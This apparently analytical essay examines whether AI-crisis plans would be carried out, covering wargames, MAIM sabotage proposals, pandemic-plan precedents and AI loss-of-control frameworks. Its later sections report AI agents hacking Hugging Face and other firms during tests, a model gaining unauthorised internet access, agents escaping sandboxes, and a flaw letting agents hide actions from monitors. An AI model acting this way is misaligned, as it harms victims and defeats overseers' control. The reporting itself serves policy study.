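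The same thing happened to officials in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, an AI model that the players' government has backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights, the numbers that make the model work, are public, so anyone can run a copy, and the government loses the influence it had over the first developer.

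These officials had no agreed threshold for calling the attacks a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had to rely on the developer's own account of how dangerous its model was. Acting against the developer was awkward because it meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong product and might have to damage a national asset. Leaders often hesitate over the harm an action might do, but these officials also faced embarrassment over their own earlier decision. A threshold agreed in advance would have saved time in the first turn. It might not have helped much in the second, because a plan that relied on the first developer could not have been carried out.

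RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which draws on another 26 games, goes beyond asking for plans and recommends emergency spending powers that legislators approve in advance and that can take effect once job losses pass a set level. This is a form of pre-delegation, but it covers spending, so a false alarm would waste money rather than start a war.

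Smith and colleagues suggest that later sessions might give players finished playbooks to criticise. That would come closer to testing whether leaders carry out plans, although criticising a playbook is easier than ordering that it be carried out. A fuller test would have one group write a plan and another group, months later, play the leaders who must decide whether to use it.

### Intelligence Rising

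In Intelligence Rising, a longer game developed at Oxford, opposing teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Microsoft and Baidu, that are all trying to build "radically transformative" AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The games lasted about four and a half hours each, almost 200 hours in total.

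The teams usually split into American and Chinese blocs, with companies joining their own country's bloc. Spying was common. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The players seem to have worked out these attacks during the game, since the patterns the paper describes don't include a plan made in advance. Some teams agreed to slow down, usually after governments had taken more control of the companies, but they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

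We can't be more precise than "often" because the paper doesn't count how many games ended in an attack. Its findings come from an independent interviewer who asked the three lead facilitators what they remembered, and people tend to remember a game that ends in war better than an uneventful one. But the facilitators saw enough attacks to become much more worried about a real conflict over AI.

### Why were the AI players more willing to act?

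The officials in Pauly's games almost never used nuclear weapons, while many players in Cyber Surprise wanted sabotage and losing blocs in Intelligence Rising often turned to force. Part of the contrast comes from comparing different actions, since sabotaging a computer system is a much smaller step than dropping a nuclear bomb. The players in the Sigma games bombed North Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, and some of those who wanted to sabotage LING MAO might have refused to bomb a data centre. A fair comparison would look at how often players in the older games chose covert action or conventional attacks, which Pauly's counts do not cover.

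The players differed too. Senior officials dominated Pauly's games, whereas analysts outnumbered government participants by about two to one in Robot Insurgency. The Stanford students' games suggest that less experienced players take more risks, but professional AI analysts may not behave like undergraduates, and RAND has not published results that separate the officials' advice from everyone else's. The exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where all the players were senior officials, produced more hesitation than aggression, but the opponents were criminals, so the players had no rival state to attack.

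The format of RAND's games probably matters more. The players face no opposing team, and RAND writes both turns in advance, so a group that recommends sabotage in the first turn does not face retaliation for it in the second. Fear of retaliation was the most common reason for restraint in the nuclear games, and players have little reason to feel it in a scripted two-hour session.

A short game also leaves out the players' future dealings with each other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. If they play only once, both choose sabotage, although both would grow faster if they cooperated. In game theory, cooperation can last when the same players expect to meet many times, because each can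 punish the other later. Governments do expect to meet again, but one that believes AGI would give its rival a permanent advantage may see the race as the last round that matters. In that case, the short game would be more realistic.

Intelligence Rising does have opponents who can retaliate, and its players still used force. The rules may have encouraged them to. The designers built the game around a race and meant it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so players arrive expecting trouble. However, Detex's designers also tried to tempt their players with nuclear weapons and failed.

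The remaining difference is what players stood to lose by waiting. In most of the nuclear games, a player who waited could still use the weapons later. In Cyber Surprise the Americans were losing their access by the day, and in Intelligence Rising a bloc that waited might face an opponent it could never catch. Menachem Begin had a similar reason for bombing Osiraq before the reactor started up. Real leaders would feel this pressure too, so this explanation is the most likely to hold outside a game. But they would have to believe that they were running out of time to act, and the players in Two Moonshots could not agree on that even though they had the same briefing.

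## Would a plan to attack a rival's AI programme be carried out?

Some players in the AI games wanted to attack a rival's programme before it was too late, and several writers outside government have proposed that real states prepare to do so. Any plans that governments have written are presumably secret, but the public proposals show what a leader would have to do to carry out such a plan.

### The public proposals

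In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, called for an international agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems. He argued that governments should be willing to enforce it by destroying a rogue data centre in an airstrike. The limits would also apply to the attacker, whereas later proposals are mostly about stopping a rival from winning the AI race.

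In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI company Scale, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate every other state, and that a state that lost control of it could get everyone killed. Rivals would fear for their survival either way, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. If every government expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. They think this situation already exists without a treaty.

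They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

| Step | What the attacker would do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spy on AI developers' staff, communications and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal a model, or secretly make its training go wrong |
| Overt cyberattack | Visibly disable data centres or the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Destroy data centres or power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centres, or threaten things unrelated to AI |

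Hendrycks and colleagues call physical attacks "likely unnecessary" and want states to get better at cyberattacks so that they can avoid physical ones. They also want governments to explain to one another in advance the steps they would take, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections that would let a rival distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, though they doubt that fortification would work, since an underground site could take three to five times as long to build and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

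The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. But the trigger for nuclear retaliation is a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook, whereas MAIM requires a government to identify a "destabilizing" AI project from intelligence before the project has hurt anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count defining the thresholds for escalation among their "wicked problems", those with no clear boundaries or test of success, so MAIM so far lists actions without an agreed trigger for them.

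Most critics of MAIM doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. An attack could bring massive retaliation, there may be no single event that forces a leader to decide, and a government that thinks it is about to gain everything may accept the risk of sabotage. This is largely Schelling's credibility problem again. But MAIM has one advantage over a threat of pure punishment, which is that successful sabotage also removes the danger, at least for a time. A leader therefore still has a reason to order it after deterrence has failed.

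Hendrycks and colleagues support their prediction with two examples from the nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive attacks on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the examples show only that frightened people consider preventive attacks.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, imagines this kind of planning inside the American government. China steals an advanced American model, and the president responds with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. The cyberattacks do little damage because China has cut its main computing site off from outside networks. American officials later consider physical attacks on Chinese data centres in case other measures fail to preserve the American lead. A fictional forecast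 can't show what a president would do, but it seems plausible that he would order the cyberattacks almost at once and leave the physical attacks as a plan.

#### What CNAS listed and what it recommended

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. Stokes asks how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China if it were imminent or already existed. He does not predict whether or when it will arrive.

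News coverage often confused the options Stokes described with the steps he recommended. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* is an example, though it quotes him. One option is to "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems", by physical infiltration or cyberattack. The "final option", which he calls the most dangerous, is to attack with missiles and bombs. "The leading state" could be the United States or China, and the United States is currently ahead, by months on most estimates, but TechRadar reads the sabotage passage as advice to Washington.

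None of the report's nine recommendations is to launch an attack. The closest is for the United States to "conduct a scenario exercise to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others concern talks with China, ways to track progress towards AGI, and programmes to cushion its effects on society.

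Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language news site, reports that he urged agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start identifying the intelligence they would need to justify such actions. In effect he was asking them to define a trigger, which MAIM also lacks. Even with an exercise and a list of intelligence needs, the government would be a long way from a finished plan.

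#### The reaction in China

The strongest Chinese response came in a commentary in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. It called talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and pointed out that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official for Asia, co-founded CNAS. The writer feared that such ideas could become official policy when think-tank staff return to government. The commentary also said "China will not let this fantasy succeed", but did not explain how. A calmer article on 华侨网 acknowledged that a think-tank report is not a decision by the American government, but complained that open discussion of bombing still poisons relations.

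Some American criticism was just as sharp. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog, thought that attacking data centres over how China might one day use them would be extremely reckless, and warned that it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

This reaction matters for MAIM because Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge. If one think-tank report can provoke talk of terrorism, an official American statement to the same effect would probably provoke a stronger reaction. China might respond by dispersing its data centres or moving them underground, which would make the threat harder to carry out.

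### What would a leader have to believe?

Suppose a US president has a finished plan for bombing China's data centres. To order the attack in peacetime, he would have to believe that China was close to AGI, that AGI would give China a decisive advantage, that the attack would delay China for long enough, and that the United States could bear the retaliation.

#### That the rival is close

Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show what is running inside it. A site used to train a dangerous new model may look much like one running an old model for customers. Hendrycks and colleagues think that spies could get inside most AI companies quite easily and that inspections could settle many remaining doubts. But even a very good source could only report what the developers thought, and developers disagree about how far away AGI is.

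People also disagree about what AGI is. CNAS warns that its emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, which is partly why it recommends tracking the inputs to AI and setting performance thresholds. A 2025 CNAS commentary lists military preemption among the policies proposed for AGI, and urges humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise ran into the same problem.

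American analysts watching China's nuclear programme in 1964 could photograph a test tower, but they were still wrong about the fuel in the bomb. The nearest equivalent for AI might be a public demonstration of a startling new system, which would convince many people, but only after the system existed. Stokes worries about a "surprise technological breakthrough" in China, but if the breakthrough really was a surprise, the president would have had no reason to order an attack beforehand.

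#### That success would be decisive

Hendrycks and colleagues compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They imagine AI finding an enemy's hidden nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, or producing a defence that could stop the missiles. A country that could do this would no longer need to fear nuclear retaliation.

Other writers expect much less from AGI. CNAS argues that neither country would automatically turn it into geopolitical dominance. Each would first have to apply the technology to particular tasks at a reasonable cost compared with the alternatives, which might not always work. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to add to the existing means of power and to follow the path of similar technologies that are not themselves destructive. Military advantages also count for less in limited wars, where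 the side with better weapons often loses because it cares less about the outcome.

The disagreement won't necessarily restrain a leader who is himself convinced. Kennedy, for instance, wanted to stop the Chinese bomb before any official had studied its effects closely. A careful study of AGI might calm a leader's fear or confirm it. In China, Hu Xiaofeng, a military professor who held the rank of major general, has co-written an article in the army's newspaper about how AGI would change war, so senior officers there are thinking about it. But CNAS judges that AGI is not yet the guiding aim of China's AI community the way it is in Silicon Valley.

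#### That an attack would delay it enough

An online post from 2026 presents a model of this problem. The model combines forecasts of American and Chinese computing power with an estimate of how quickly software will improve. The modeller then removes some of one country's computing power and calculates how much later that country reaches a given level of AI.

| Attack | Result in the model |
|---|---|
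| One attack that destroys 50 to 90 percent of a country's existing computing power | Very little delay, because new chips soon replace the lost ones |
| One attack on the production of chips | A peak delay almost ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Both at once | A similar peak, but the attack stays effective for longer |
| Both, followed by the continued destruction of most new computing power | The longest delay |

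The modeller suggests treating bombing as a way to gain roughly one to five years. In the model, no attack in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three. Even these delays would require striking several dozen sites, some perhaps more than once. The attacked government could also take over the surviving computing power and give it to its leading company. In the model, this almost cancels the effect of a single attack on both data centres and chip production. After a weaker attack, the leading company could even end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have had.

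This is one unreviewed model, and its results depend heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that the attacked country keeps building as fast as it can, but private investors might refuse to pay for new data centres that an enemy could bomb, which would lengthen the delay. It covers only computing power, so it leaves out attacks on electricity supplies and the loss of skilled staff. It also assumes that the attacker always knows where the targets are and destroys the intended share of them. A real air force would probably do worse, which would shorten the delay. The software forecast is especially uncertain because it describes a period in which AI systems do much of the research.

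If the estimates are roughly right, the delay would be similar to, or somewhat shorter than, the four or five years that American officials expected from an attack on China's nuclear sites in 1964, which they did not think was enough. But the value of a delay depends on how the attacker would use it. An American government six months behind could use two extra years to take the lead. A government that wanted the time for safety research would gain less, because the attacked country would probably move its work into protected military sites and speed it up, much as Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret after the Osiraq raid.

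An attack on chip production is most useful early, when the rival has installed few of the chips it will eventually need, but at that stage there is little evidence that its programme is dangerous. By the time there is good evidence, most of the necessary chips are already in place. Waiting until the last moment, as in Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes, would therefore work badly against AI.

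#### That retaliation is bearable

In the nuclear cases, expected retaliation best distinguished the attacks leaders ordered from those they refused. China today could retaliate far more heavily than any country whose nuclear sites have been attacked in peacetime. Unlike in 1964, it has nuclear weapons that can reach American cities. Nobody could weaken China's defences beforehand, as Israel had weakened Iran's, without starting the war the president would be trying to avoid. Fuhrmann's history includes no peacetime attack on the nuclear programme of a country that already had nuclear weapons.

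A president might hope to keep the attack small, announce its limited purpose and offer talks the same day. The announcement would be more believable if he needed to destroy only two or three buildings. If he attacked several dozen targets on the Chinese mainland, Chinese commanders would have to decide within minutes or hours whether the attack was the start of a general war.

Fear could still outweigh all this. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials in an AI race might accept terrible risks to avoid losing. A president who really believed that China would soon be able to disarm the United States for good might rather face retaliation now than be helpless later. Begin reasoned somewhat similarly about Iraq in 1981, although Iraq could do very little to Israel in return.

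#### All four together

If the president thinks each of the four claims is 70 percent likely to be true, and the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is only 24 percent. In practice they are linked. Evidence that China's AI had become frighteningly capable would make the first two claims more likely, but it would also mean that the best time to attack had passed. A president doesn't need certainty to act, and a small chance of permanent defeat could justify a dangerous gamble in his mind. But he would have to weigh that chance against the harm of a war, which is much easier to imagine.

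While the United States leads, China has more reason than the United States to want to delay its rival's programme, but is less able to attack it. The modeller thinks a Chinese attack would be almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets, much further from home, and the attack would cut off the imported chips its own industry depends on.

A president would also have alternatives to attacking. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in May 2026, they told their officials to set up a channel for further talks on AI. CNAS recommends preparing to copy or steal Chinese AGI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that countries plan to ride out the transition to AGI. Alternatives do not always prevent an attack, and the United States bombed Iran during negotiations, but they make it easier for a doubtful leader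 to refuse.

On this evidence, an American president would probably decline to bomb China's data centres in peacetime, even with a complete plan and fairly good intelligence. This prediction can't be made confidently, because no leader has faced a rival with anything like AGI. A president would be most likely to attack if he or she was unusually sure about China's progress and thought that a few sites mattered more than all the others.

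### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres

In March 2026, after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechRadar claims, without giving details, that the attacks knocked American "warfighting capabilities" offline, and treats them as a sign that bombing is a fairly effective way to neutralise AI systems. Even if the claim is right, interrupting a service is much easier than holding back a country's AI research for years, and American companies do most of their AI research far from the Gulf.

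Iran was already at war, so it did not have to decide whether to start one over AI. There is also no sign that it was trying to stop the United States from reaching AGI. Countries at war have more ordinary reasons to attack data centres. Fortune (2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American air force general, considers data a "strategic asset" because the Pentagon will rely on data infrastructure to connect its aircraft, missiles, drones and defences. An enemy that agrees will treat data centres as military targets, much like radar stations or fuel depots.

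The attacks are therefore comparable to Iraq's bombing of the Bushehr power plant in the 1980s, not to Israel's raid on Osiraq. They still suggest that leaders will not treat data centres as off limits just because civilians own and use them. They also support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that data centres are hard to protect. If the United States and China were already at war, over Taiwan for example, either might well carry out a plan to bomb the other's data centres.

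### Sabotage and cyberattack

Leaders have been much more willing to order secret or electronic attacks than to send bombers. American and Israeli agencies reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged centrifuges at Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. George W. Bush and Barack Obama are both said to have approved the operation, and neither bombed the plant. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes at the last moment but, according to press reports, let a cyberattack on Iranian military computers go ahead.

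Stokes expects the same to be true of AGI. Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, quotes him as reasoning that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as normal practice below the level of war, so sabotaging an AGI project this way might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed in their relations. Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise were likewise ready to recommend sabotage.

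The lowest step of the ladder is already in use. In September 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, detected an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had manipulated the company's coding tool into trying to break into about thirty organisations around the world, and succeeded in some cases. *When AI runs the operations*, by Kraprayoon and Ee, cites the national cyber strategy that Trump released in March 2026. The strategy makes a general commitment to adopt AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks on their own) for "network defense and disruption". It does not mention a rival's AGI project, but agencies that build such tools for other purposes could offer them to a president who wanted to slow one down.

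A leader might agree to a cyberattack because it may kill nobody, and they can deny it or stop after the first attempt. They can also be less certain that the project is dangerous, because a mistaken attack on a harmless one would do limited damage. Of the four beliefs that bombing requires, the one about retaliation is much easier to hold for a cyberattack.

Leaders would find it harder to be confident that sabotage would delay a rival's AI programme enough. No public model estimates how much time it would gain, and the operation against Natanz slowed Iran's programme without stopping it. An attacker can often use a particular software flaw only once, because the victim then fixes it. After a few such attacks, an AI company would probably disconnect its most important computers from outside networks and check its staff more carefully. A government that relied on sabotage would need a steady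 supply of new methods, and it might not know whether the last one had worked. Theft would also be difficult. Stokes concedes that for decades American intelligence agencies have not organised themselves to gather technological secrets.

Secrecy also makes sabotage less useful as a deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training an AI model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, which would help to hide an attack. But engineers who blame an accident will start again, and their government will not learn that its rival has carried out a threat. If the attacker admits the sabotage, it gives up the deniability that made the order easy to give. The victim may also struggle to tell a limited operation against one AI project from preparations for an attack on its armed forces, especially if the intruders have entered networks that serve both.

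Such a ladder is hard to classify by the outcomes used here. If a plan offered only air strikes and the president ordered sabotage, he would have declined the plan. If it listed every step from espionage to bombing, he could order sabotage, the second step, and say he had carried out the plan. Its supporters might then count MAIM as a success, although the president had refused the only measures that could have destroyed the rival's data centres.

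## Have plans for dangerous AI incidents been carried out?

Stopping a dangerous AI system at home is unlikely to provoke a foreign military attack, whereas bombing a rival's data centres could. The decision could still be hard, because a leader might have to shut down something that people and companies depend on while experts still disagree about the danger. Governments faced a similar decision in early 2020, when Covid-19 was spreading. Britain and the United States both had written plans for a pandemic.

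### What governments did with their pandemic plans

Britain's only national plan was the Department of Health's 2011 strategy for pandemic influenza. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the planners thought it would almost certainly be impossible to contain a new virus, either abroad or in Britain. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives and rely on people to voluntarily follow its advice on hygiene and limiting contact. The planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those would die if no treatment worked, which meant up to 837,500 deaths in the population of 2020. They aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

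On 23 March 2020 ministers instead ordered people to stay at home. The strategy had stopped far short of a compulsory lockdown. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the lockdown was "contrived in real time", with no guidelines for when to start it. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, concluded in *Chairs statement M1* (2024) that the government had neither applied nor adapted the strategy. By the definitions used here, ministers declined the plan.

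There was good reason to give up Britain's pandemic strategy. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Covid inquiry that it was "woefully inadequate" because it was meant for dealing with a disaster, not for preventing one. But he had been responsible for it since July 2018. Officials noted in November 2018, and again a year later, that it needed a "refresh", by which they meant a minor update. Hancock had no other plan to use when he gave up the strategy.

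In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett criticises the delay that followed. She calls February 2020 "a lost month", in which all four governments of the United Kingdom relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was prepared. She cites evidence that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July. That figure is less certain than it sounds, because nobody could observe what an earlier lockdown would have done. She also thinks that milder restrictions, introduced early enough, might have made a lockdown unnecessary.

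Part of the problem was that Covid-19 did not match the events the plans were written for. Officials had described the influenza strategy as "ready for flu, ready for anything". The health service had a separate programme for rare and very dangerous infections, with routines for testing patients, tracing their contacts and isolating them, but nobody had prepared to do this for a whole country. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says that Covid-19 fell into the gap between the two. The planners for Berlin in 1961 made much the same mistake.

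The lack of a plan can't explain all the failings, though. By the autumn of 2020, ministers had better data, more tests and the experience of one lockdown, and scientists had long predicted a second wave. The UK government still did not impose a short lockdown in late September or early October. Hallett thinks one might have shortened or even prevented the longer lockdown in November, and she calls the repetition of earlier failings "inexcusable". Scottish ministers quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

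#### The American playbook

The United States had a document closer to what writers on AI emergencies now want. The National Security Council's *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016) covered any dangerous new disease, not only influenza. It listed questions for officials to ask, the agencies that could answer them, and the decisions that might have to go to senior officials. It also set specific triggers for each phase of the response, with separate sections for a disease still abroad and one already in the country.

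KFF Health News' *NSC's Pandemic Handbook Listed Out Step-By-Step Instructions For The White House* (2020), a summary of press reports from that March, says that President Trump's administration ignored the 69-page pandemic playbook written under President Obama. Administration officials replied that newer plans had superseded it, according to Mediaite's *Trump WH Reportedly Ignored Obama-Era NSC ‘Playbook’ for Pandemic Response*. A new government may replace its predecessor's plans, but the response was slow whichever plan was in force.

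The dates come from *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. The report harshly criticizes a Republican administration, but the chronology does not depend on its opinions. The United States confirmed its first case on 21 January 2020. Late that month Trump heard a warning, passed on from Chinese scientists, to compare the outbreak to the 1918 pandemic rather than the much smaller SARS outbreak of 2003. On 31 January the government declared a public health emergency and restricted travel from China. It made its first broad attempt to slow the spread inside the country on 16 March, 55 days after the first case.

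Responsibility for coordinating the response changed hands three times during those weeks. The National Security Council had it from 14 January, the health department from 29 January, the vice president from 26 February and the disaster agency FEMA from 19 March. Government Executive (2021) reports that government auditors found similar confusion over the flights that brought Americans home from abroad. Divisions of the health department did not know who was in charge, and they were still blaming one another more than a year later.

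An existing plan added to the confusion. The Hill's *Watchdog report faults chaotic and unsafe response to early pandemic overseas evacuations* reports that two of those divisions expected the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to run the quarantine, partly because of an emergency plan for Ebola. CDC officials said the Ebola section did not apply to other diseases. As a result, people doing the same work on the same military base wore different protective equipment.

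### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Planners have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI emergency. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It also found that developers' published safety policies had no consistent approach to raising the alarm.

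They also doubt that the alarm would come in time. Detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. If an AI system gained control of enough resources before anyone noticed, containment might no longer work. Somani and colleagues therefore want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on signs of danger. They also want governments to consider compulsory incident reports, and they want developers to write escalation procedures, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures they can use quickly.

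Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, tried to supply the missing definition by grading the danger. They took 12 scenarios from the literature and placed each according to how much harm it would do and how hard it would be to stop. They then proposed three degrees:

| Degree | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, and below the economic threshold the US government uses for a national-level event |
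| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible |
| Strict loss of control | Permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction |

They admit the boundaries are not exact. Their practical advice is mainly about prevention, such as giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. They also call for emergency plans that are "wide-reaching" and "easy-to-enact", because they expect some system will eventually malfunction even if developers learn to give AI the intended goals.

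Whether a plan applied would depend on how "loss of control" was defined. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which Stix and colleagues quote, includes cases where an AI system "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers, and this has already happened many times. There has probably never been a loss of control as defined in the Singapore Consensus, a statement by AI researchers, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues worry that vague definitions will produce false alarms and make people sceptical of real ones.

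#### Who can order what

The law does more to make companies report an AI emergency than to give officials the power to end one. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, including loss of control, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. In the European Union, companies that follow the official code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess and reduce the risk of losing control, and they promise a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

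| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Stop its own training and withdraw models that it runs itself | It can't recall a model whose weights are public |
| California's emergency office | Receive incident reports | It can't use the reporting law to stop a model |
| The European Commission | Require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model sold in the EU | Its power concerns the European market, not training elsewhere |
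| British ministers | Make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act, a general emergency law | They did not use it even for Covid-19 |
| The US president | Try to use general emergency powers | Congress has not written any of them for AI |

In most cases, then, only the developer can stop a dangerous system quickly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues that governments now need to go beyond transparency laws. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that in November the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that was too dangerous. In the meantime, several companies, including Anthropic, have signed a voluntary agreement with Trump to police themselves.

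Nobody has authority over an AI incident that spreads between the United States and China. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as the one players feared in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise when they could not tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack. But each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other, and neither could order the other's companies to do anything. The two governments also described the accompanying talks differently, with Washington calling them a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing's statement the next day calling them an AI dialogue.

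### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents for their hacking ability, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

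Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, although a developer's engineers are usually expected to be the first to notice a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Other developers then looked through their own records. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what they found:

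- On 30 July Anthropic reported that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. Staff discovered this by reviewing 141,000 test runs.
- On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during a test.
- On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. It did so after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

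Telling the victim is probably the easiest step in any incident plan, and it often came late. The first of the breaches at Anthropic dated from April, more than three months before the company disclosed them. Google's disclosure took about four months. Anthropic's staff apparently did not know what their models had done until they searched, which is a failure of monitoring. It is less clear when Google's staff found out. If they knew well before the newspaper asked, the company failed to act on what it already knew, which would be worse.

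All these incidents look like deviations on Stix and colleagues' scale, since people contained them and there is no sign of national damage. Nobody reported any injuries, so the loss-of-control clause in California's law probably did not apply. A government emergency plan written for a catastrophe would rightly have gone unused, leaving the decisions to the companies.

OpenAI's largest response to the Hugging Face attack was to pause some training. On 18 August it said that it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at practice tasks, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI announced the pause 29 days after discovering that its agents were responsible for the attack, although the pause may have begun earlier.

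#### The September pause

The next pause came much faster. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. OpenAI contained it and stopped other training and testing with its most capable models, along with much of their internal use. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. These dates imply that the pause began on or very near the day of the incident.

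During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They sometimes succeeded, and the company says it then fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its ability to shut systems down. It also says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had published a trial review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups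 had not verified this. A plan to stop a misbehaving model depends on someone seeing the misbehaviour, so a model that could hide its actions could prevent the plan from being triggered.

On 28 September, a week after that month's incident, news broke that OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for October. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters quotes the Wall Street Journal as reporting that, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. This is probably the year's clearest case of a company giving up expected revenue before the model in question had harmed anyone outside the company.

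### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Nothing suggests that OpenAI had a public plan for any of these pauses, but it did have one for another danger. Several developers have published if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI's are in its Preparedness Framework. In the 2025 version, the highest level for hacking ability is "Critical", which covers models that could, for example, attack many well-defended systems without human help. The framework committed OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until the company had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

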